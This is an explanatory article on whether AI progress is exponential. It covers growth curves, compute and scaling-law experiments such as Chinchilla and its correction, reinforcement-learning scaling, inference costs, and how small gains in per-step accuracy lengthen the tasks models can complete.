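# Is AI progress exponential, and can jumps between model generations be extrapolated?

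## What it means for AI progress to be exponential

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is exponential if a stated measure of it grows by a constant factor in each equal period of time. Such a measure has a fixed doubling time, so if it doubles in seven months, it doubles again in the next seven. People also use the word loosely for anything that moves fast. Those who disagree about whether AI is "on an exponential" or "hitting a wall" often have different quantities in mind, such as the computing power used to build a system, the difficulty of the tasks it can do, or the revenue of the companies that sell it. Forecasters who expect later steps to be as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, two language models from the American company OpenAI, therefore have to say which quantity they are measuring and what curve they expect it to follow.

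### Basic terms

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, programs that produce text and computer code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training gradually adjusts a very large number of values inside the model to improve its output by some criterion. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. This method works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers.

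Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question or work on a task, and a developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given level of performance requires. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

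A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. It is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A model generation is a release that its developer presents as a new main version, such as GPT-4, GPT-5 or GPT-6. Developers choose when to use a new number, so the time and compute between two generations can vary.

### Growth curves

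The table shows four invented quantities that all stand at 1 in the first year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 1 each year) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Power law (square of the year) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
| Exponential (double each year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
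| S-curve (ceiling of 40) | 1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 18.0 | 24.9 | 30.7 | 34.7 | 37.2 |

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Here the input is the year number, and doubling it quadruples the output: 4 in year 2, 16 in year 4, 64 in year 8. The power law is larger than the exponential through year 6. But its yearly growth falls from 300% at the start to 23% in year 10, while the exponential keeps growing by 100% a year and overtakes it in year 7.

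Two measurements are enough to compute the doubling time of an exponential. If a quantity goes from A₁ to A₂ in a time T, its doubling time is

D = T / log₂(A₂ / A₁).

A quantity that grows by half in a year doubles every 1.7 years, and one that grows tenfold in a year doubles every 3.6 months. A doubling time can be calculated for any growing quantity, but growth is exponential only if the doubling time stays the same from one period to the next. If it keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date and so can describe a real process only for a limited time.

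The S-curve almost doubles each year at first, then bends and levels off. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the rule for its common form, the logistic curve, as an exponential with a brake:

growth per unit of time = kA − kA²/K,

where A is the quantity, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. While A is small, the brake hardly matters. The yearly gain is largest at half the ceiling, which the table's curve passes soon after year 6. This is the inflection point, after which the curve flattens towards a plateau. Someone who had only the first three years of data would be comparing 3.7 with 4, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

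### Inputs, ability, price and use

At least four kinds of quantity go by the name of AI progress, and they need not grow in the same way.

Exponential growth is best documented in the inputs to AI development. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Together, these trends have increased the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved roughly threefold a year, so effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues call this figure conservative and warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds.

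None of this settles how fast ability grows. Suppose that ability has logarithmic returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same fixed amount to it:

ability = a + b · log₁₀(compute).

If ability rises by b for each 1-point rise in the base-10 logarithm of compute, and compute grows tenfold every year, then ability rises by b every year. Its growth is linear even though compute grows exponentially. If ability instead grew in proportion to compute, it would grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between. Experiments on scaling laws (the measured relations between compute, data and a model's error) provide evidence about which is closer to the truth.

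The price of a fixed ability can fall steeply even if the best models don't improve. By the same report's estimate, better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An exponential fall in price makes existing abilities available to more people and can help developers build stronger models, but it doesn't measure what the strongest model can do.

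The revenue and capital spending of AI companies have grown roughly exponentially, according to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), but any effect on employment remains hard to make out. An expert panel that reviews the state of AI for Stanford University every five years found no effect in macroeconomic data either, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). Revenue often grows fast while customers are first adopting a successful technology, so its growth is weak evidence about whether AI ability is growing exponentially.

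### Why the answer depends on the scale

Even for ability alone, the shape of the curve depends on the units. Suppose the best model scores 50 points on a test this year, the top score rises by 10 points each year, and the longest job the best model can finish doubles with every 10 points, from one hour at 50 points to two hours at 60, four at 70 and eight at 80. The score grows linearly, while the job length grows exponentially. Job length in hours equals 2 raised to the power (score − 50)/10, so either number can be computed from the other, and more testing could never show which curve is the true one.

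Progress in chess programs can be described as either linear or exponential, depending on how strength is measured. Ord points out that the programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the rating system used for chess players and programs, and that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in a game, so a program that gained 120 points a year would double its odds against a fixed opponent every year.

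Lewis makes the same case about the two graphs that people most often use to sum up AI progress. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and it looks like a fairly straight line. The other curves upward. It shows the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Lewis compared each model's time horizon with the share of METR's tasks it completed, and found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about 6 percentage points in that share. On his reading, the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different scales. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon to put it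 on a roughly linear scale. An upward bend on that scale means that the horizon in hours has begun to double faster.

In measurement theory, calling growth linear requires an interval scale, on which each unit stands for the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Calling it exponential also requires a true zero, because "twice as much" has no meaning without one (2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C). Lewis argues that benchmark scores can reliably show that one model is better than another at something, but not by how much.

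One scale may still be preferable to another because its units, such as hours, dollars or odds of winning, have a meaning outside the test that benchmark points lack. Odds of winning measure chess ability well, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. Task length is a weaker measure of general ability. Lewis notes that METR's 50% time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes measured ability itself, that one update would be a greater advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. This objection applies only to using task length as a measure of general ability, and does not dispute the 719-minute figure.

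A scale is also more trustworthy if it predicts results in practical use. The evidence that time horizons do this is mixed at best. According to Lewis, METR's horizon rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026, while METR's own studies of software engineers moved from a 20% slowdown with AI to a heavily qualified 20% speed-up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that forecasts based on benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish. Lewis concludes that economic measures are the least bad summary, since people can interpret dollars and jobs without a theory of intelligence. But these measures also change with prices, habits and how fast firms reorganise, so they are slow and noisy evidence about the models.

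### Four positions

The simplest view is that exponential growth will continue. The length of task that models complete with 80% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend this trend to 2030 in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. At that rate, task length grows a little over threefold per year and more than a thousandfold in six years. They describe this as AI becoming over 1,000 times as capable, which assumes that capability is proportional to task length, though they add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

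Others accept that the inputs grow exponentially and conclude that progress is linear. They argue that returns are logarithmic, meaning that ability gains a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in resources. Since resources have been growing tenfold at a steady pace, ability climbs in a straight line. These returns diminish strongly but never amount to a plateau, because progress slows only as much as the growth of resources slows. By a rough calculation from the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, if spending stopped rising and only hardware kept improving, compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of nearly fourfold. A tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of less than two, and an improvement that recently took two and a half years would take about eight. If algorithms also kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the slowdown would be much milder, with effective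 compute growing tenfold every year and a half instead of every year. The argument's weak point is its premise that ability gains "a fixed amount", which presupposes a scale for measuring ability. Lewis offers one way to get such a scale. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with the task's difficulty, so a model that improves in equal steps would handle exponentially longer tasks. He treats the choice between calling this progress linear and calling it exponential as a matter of taste.

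Another view is that a plateau is near. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit an S-curve to METR's data and find that the inflection point has already passed. They do this to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they don't claim to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Much growth can also remain after an inflection point, and the S-curve in the table still doubles after its own. Constantin reports that the Stanford panel reaches a related view by looking at the inputs to scaling. It holds that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase, which would change how progress is made but need not stop it.

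The opposite expectation is that growth is becoming faster than exponential. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives a common reason to expect this of time horizons: a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months as well. Another reason is that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, rely on a METR estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI. They forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. However, a single doubling of the pace could equally be a step from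 one steady exponential rate to a higher one. Growth is faster than exponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Ord thinks several of these shapes could plausibly appear in turn. Progress would be exponential while humans do the research, then grow faster than any exponential as AI takes over more of the work and each round of improvement takes less time. Training runs and experiments need some minimum time, so once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a faster rate than before. Finally, it would slow as ability nears a ceiling, forming an S-curve.

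## What experiments show about adding compute and data

Experiments can help settle whether exponentially growing inputs make ability grow exponentially. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure each model's error, and fit a formula to the results. These formulas, called scaling laws, have predicted the behaviour of larger models well enough for companies to plan expensive training runs around them. They also show that each further increase in compute or data brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

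### How a scaling experiment works

Researchers measure a language model's error as a loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. The average would be zero if the model always gave the right token a probability of 1, and about 2.08 if it always gave it 1/8.

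The scale of a training run depends on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D, the number of tokens in the training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the training compute is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting it. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The largest models still followed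 the trend, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

These returns are small. According to the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the result was influential because the power laws held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could use small models, which are cheaper to train, to predict how a large one would perform.

Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and the training text only 1.8 times as long. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) tested this advice with more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It estimated the best split in three ways: by varying the length of training for models of fixed size, by searching for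 the best model size at each of nine compute budgets, and by fitting one formula to all the final losses. In all three estimates, parameters and text should grow roughly equally, each about tripling for every tenfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training schedule for every model, which made training on less text look less effective than it is.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same amount of compute as that of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

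### The formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method uses a formula that separates the sources of error:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable (a sentence that begins "She lives in" can reasonably continue in many ways). A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited training data. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks towards zero as N and D grow, while E stays the same. Researchers fit E and the positive constants A, B, a and b to the measured losses.

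The constants in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, and rounding the constants for print made the fit worse. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave an extremely narrow confidence interval for how fast model size should grow with compute. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably carried out fewer than 500.

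The new fit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent b from 0.28 to 0.37. The old constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the ratio of 20 that the other two methods gave and Chinchilla used. The new constants resolve the contradiction by also giving about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check by reading data from graphs more precisely. It confirmed that the interval should have been more than forty times wider and that model size and training text should still grow together.

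### A worked example

With the corrected constants, the formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For any compute budget, one split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. The table shows the result for a budget of 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of Chinchilla's, and for budgets 10 and 100 times as large.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
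|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 billion | 0.57 trillion | 0.215 | 2.032 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072 and the next by only 0.048. Each multiplies the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by 0.66, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute. For a loss of L, e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the right tokens. Over the two increases, this mean probability rises from 13.1% to 14.1% and then to 14.8%, and the floor on the loss limits it to 16.2%.

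These gains require more text as well as a larger model. If a developer kept the model at 29 billion parameters and used the first tenfold increase entirely to train on more text, the loss would fall to 1.972 instead of 1.960. Even with unlimited text, it would not fall below 1.927.

All three rows are extrapolations, because the experiments behind the fit used models of up to about 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because its slope can differ between experimental regimes. The floor, E, is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, about a third of the reducible loss in the table's last row. As models approach the floor, this uncertainty becomes larger relative to the loss that remains to be removed.

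### From loss to growth over time

In the worked example, returns are even weaker than logarithmic, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only two-thirds as much as the previous one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the reducible loss would shrink by a third each year and the total loss would level off.

The scaling laws therefore give no reason to expect ability to grow exponentially with compute. If ability grows exponentially over time, the cause must be some combination of exponentially growing inputs, better algorithms, and the way a lower loss turns into ability. Chinchilla improved on Gopher through a better method, which was to split compute differently between model size and training data. By the corrected formula, a model with the best split would have matched Gopher's loss with about half of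 Gopher's compute. A lower loss can also turn into a large gain in ability, because a small reduction in the error at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks that a model can finish.

A model's ability may keep improving even as its loss levels off. The floor that the loss approaches is the loss of an ideal predictor, and some tokens are very hard to predict well, such as the result of a long calculation or the last line of a proof. These tokens are a small part of ordinary text, so a model could become much better at predicting them while its average loss barely changed.

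Scores on practical tasks can also show diminishing returns. In a programming example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. On the same trend, a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. But these projections covered only the effect of added compute, and record pass rates already exceeded them when CSET reported them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

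### Ord's argument from logarithmic returns

Ord argues that graphs often used to show the success of scaling are evidence that the compute required rises rapidly. His main example is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). The chart shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rising in a nearly straight line as compute increases. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates from the chart that going from about 20% to 80% accuracy takes about 100 times the inference compute. If reaching 20% takes one unit of compute, reaching 50% takes ten and reaching 80% takes a hundred, so the first 30-point gain takes 9 extra units and the second takes 90.

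Computer scientists usually regard a problem as intractable if equal gains require exponentially growing resources, because brute-force search behaves this way. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this pattern. They cut the compute needed for every score by the same factor, so each equal gain in score still requires multiplying compute by the same amount. He accepts that AI has improved impressively over time, but he argues that it has improved very little per unit of resources.

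One reply is that the cost of computation is also falling exponentially. If hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of a fixed workload fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after about 20 months the tenfold increase in compute that produced a 30-point gain would cost no more than the original workload. A developer with a constant budget could therefore make linear progress. This reply is compatible with Ord's reading of the chart, because a lower price for the required compute does not change the slope.

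Another reply is that a model's value need not follow its loss or test scores. CSET suggests that a relatively small improvement in performance may be enough to unlock a valuable or dangerous use. Ord accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than technical measures of quality. But a predictable improvement may not be worth its cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. This is one case, so it can't show how value usually relates to loss.

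### Scaling reinforcement learning

The laws described so far concern pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the reinforcement learning that follows it, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured its pass rate, the share of answers that were correct, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted an S-curve:

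R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^s).

R is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and M is the ceiling. H is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. Almost all the improvement happens within a limited range of compute. If s is 1, a tenth of H gives 9% of the possible gain, H gives 50%, ten times H gives 91%, and a hundred times H gives 99%.

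Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the rest. The model's pass rate stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This is strong evidence that the formula can predict results over a short range, but the test extended only to twice the compute used for fitting.

The ceiling depended on the training method. The recommended recipe had a ceiling of 61%, and in an earlier comparison, using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model did better still, matching the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey that first appeared in 2024 and now covers this later work. Each ceiling therefore applies to a particular model, method and set of problems, and developers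 can change all three. A pass rate also cannot exceed 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, even if the model is still improving on harder problems.

Later experiments show that an S-curve is hard to recognise before it bends. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps. Both fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable, so the early data could not show which model would level off. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off and followed the S-curve more closely on several tests and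 on average.

This makes it hard to interpret the steady gains that developers report. Meta reports that its Muse Spark model's success on training tasks grew log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps, and that its performance on tasks it had not seen also improved smoothly. Microsoft AI (2026) reports log-linear gains over many thousands of steps for its model MAI-Thinking-1. Both companies are describing their own products, and the middle of an S-curve can also look like a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

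In game-playing programs, the choice of scale again determines whether returns look logarithmic. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained small neural networks on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They had every pair of trained programs play the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which on the usual Elo scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 4.0 and 3.6. The rating therefore grows logarithmically with compute, while the odds of winning follow a power law.

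Zheng and colleagues could extrapolate the Elo trend to as much as a hundred times the compute, but not the average game score. They also found that the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with compute, and they argue that some environments may have no scaling law. Their programs were far smaller and narrower than language models, so the slopes are weak evidence of how fast language models will improve.

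Reinforcement learning may also make a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. Cheng and colleagues compared success on a single attempt with the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Training often raised single-attempt success but lowered the chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task the model rarely solved before training, single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Whether additional training widens the range of solvable problems therefore depends on the model, the training material and the task.

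### Training longer or thinking longer

Developers can improve a reasoning model's answers with more reinforcement learning or more inference compute. Ord compares the two using OpenAI's o1 chart. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from the same increase in inference compute. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute but only 100 times the inference compute. OpenAI's chart for o1's successor, o3, is consistent with this, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

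Such large increases were possible because reinforcement learning started from a very low base. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to total training compute. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost tenfold each time. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers were close to the point where the two are equal. OpenAI had increased pretraining compute about a hundredfold between each of the early GPT generations. Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one of these generations to the next would take about 1,000 times the inference compute or 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that reinforcement learning could not feasibly deliver even one more such jump through compute alone.

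The millionfold figure is a rough estimate, because it combines slopes read from a few charts with outside estimates of how training and inference trade off. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference often gives the better return, but questions the evidence for Ord's slope because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the chart had few data points, and training methods had probably improved since. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the recommended recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older method, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. This result weakens Ord's claim that better algorithms shift the line without changing its slope, at least for reinforcement learning, but the returns still diminish.

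A developer pays to train a model once, but someone pays for inference compute every time the model works on a task. According to Ord, a hundredfold increase in inference compute typically raises a model's score on reasoning tests from about 20% to 80%, although some models level off earlier on some tests.

Epoch AI replies that this burden shrinks quickly, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold. If costs kept falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a result that now costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary answer would, in two to three years, cost no more than an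 ordinary answer does today. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow. Much of it comes from training small models to imitate large ones. These small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, and below some size they may be unable to carry out long and varied tasks.

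## How small gains in accuracy become large gains in task length

A long task gives a model many chances to fail. A model that makes one mistake in every hundred steps will usually finish a ten-step task but almost never a thousand-step one. Cutting its error rate from 1% to 0.1% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a single-step test, yet it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. This arithmetic could explain how returns to compute can diminish while the length of tasks AI can finish grows exponentially.

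### From accuracy to length

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened in the other steps, and that a single error ruins the whole task. The model then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.5 gives the length that it completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

The approximation is good when p is close to 1. For a 50% success rate, accuracy of 99% gives about 69 steps and 99.9% gives about 693, so dividing the error rate by ten multiplies the length by about ten. For an 80% success rate, ln(0.8) replaces ln(0.5), and the lengths fall to about 22 and 223 steps.

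*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and notes that task length grows hyperbolically with accuracy, rising without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Growth over time depends on how quickly the error rate falls. If it falls by a constant factor each year, task length grows exponentially.

Scaling laws are one reason to expect this pattern. If the error rate is proportional to compute raised to the power −a, and compute grows g-fold a year, then task length grows by a factor of gᵃ a year. The table uses an illustrative value of a = 0.3, which means that ten times the compute halves the error rate.

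| Compute | Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.4 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 3.1 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 6.6 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 13.5 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 27 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 55 | 78% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds less accuracy than the one before, with gains shrinking from 20 percentage points to 1.25, but task length roughly doubles each time. If compute grows fivefold a year, task length grows by a factor of 5^0.3, or about 1.6, each year and doubles about every 17 months.

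Time horizons have grown faster than that. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is exponential. Rounded to four months, that is eightfold growth a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, *a* would have to be about 1.3. It would have to be about 0.9 if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. With *a* at 0.3, effective compute would have to grow about a thousandfold a year.

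The exponents in pretraining experiments are much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05 for total loss, which Ord described to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, as "a pretty bad scaling relationship". In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 0.18. If step errors fell that slowly and compute grew fivefold a year, task length would double in about two and a half years. Average loss is only a rough guide to whether an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) takes the right next step, so step errors may fall at a different rate from loss. But the gap between the exponents suggests that larger pretraining runs alone don't explain the growth in task length.

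Error correction is one possible source of the rest. If a model with 99% accuracy notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, it performs like a model with 99.9% accuracy and can complete tasks ten times as long. But if it makes an error it can't correct on one step in a thousand, however much compute its developer adds, the length it completes half the time can never exceed 693 steps, and exponential growth in task length must level off.

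### An experiment with long but easy tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep going when every step is easy. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

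In the basic version, seven models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and answered without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. The larger models lasted much longer than the smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first turn was almost the same. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four model sizes from each family, too few to fit a scaling law.

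The models also became less accurate as the task went on, which contradicts the formula's assumption of a constant p. Either the length of the input or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of a model's previous answers with one that contained a chosen share of errors. With a flawless record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the input caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a flawless record almost perfectly but still got worse when the record contained mistakes.

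Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. Their context also excluded the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them solve each turn independently.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 added up 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,940. The difference in accuracy is only 0.04 percentage points, too small for an ordinary single-step test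 to detect, but it makes the feasible task five times as long.

Adding numbers is an unusually simple long task. A model can add them in any order or in groups, so the number of words may overstate how many steps it performs in sequence. In real work, a model has many possible actions, often several good plans, and chances to undo its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore consider success on their test necessary but not sufficient for completing long tasks in practice.

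### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's software and research tasks, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 2^(−t/h),

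where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, which is why it can't do a two-day task reliably just by doing a one-day task twice.

Under the model, every agent's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original study, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. A constant ratio also implies that both horizons grow at the same rate, and METR had found doubling times of 212 days at 50% success and 213 days at 80%.

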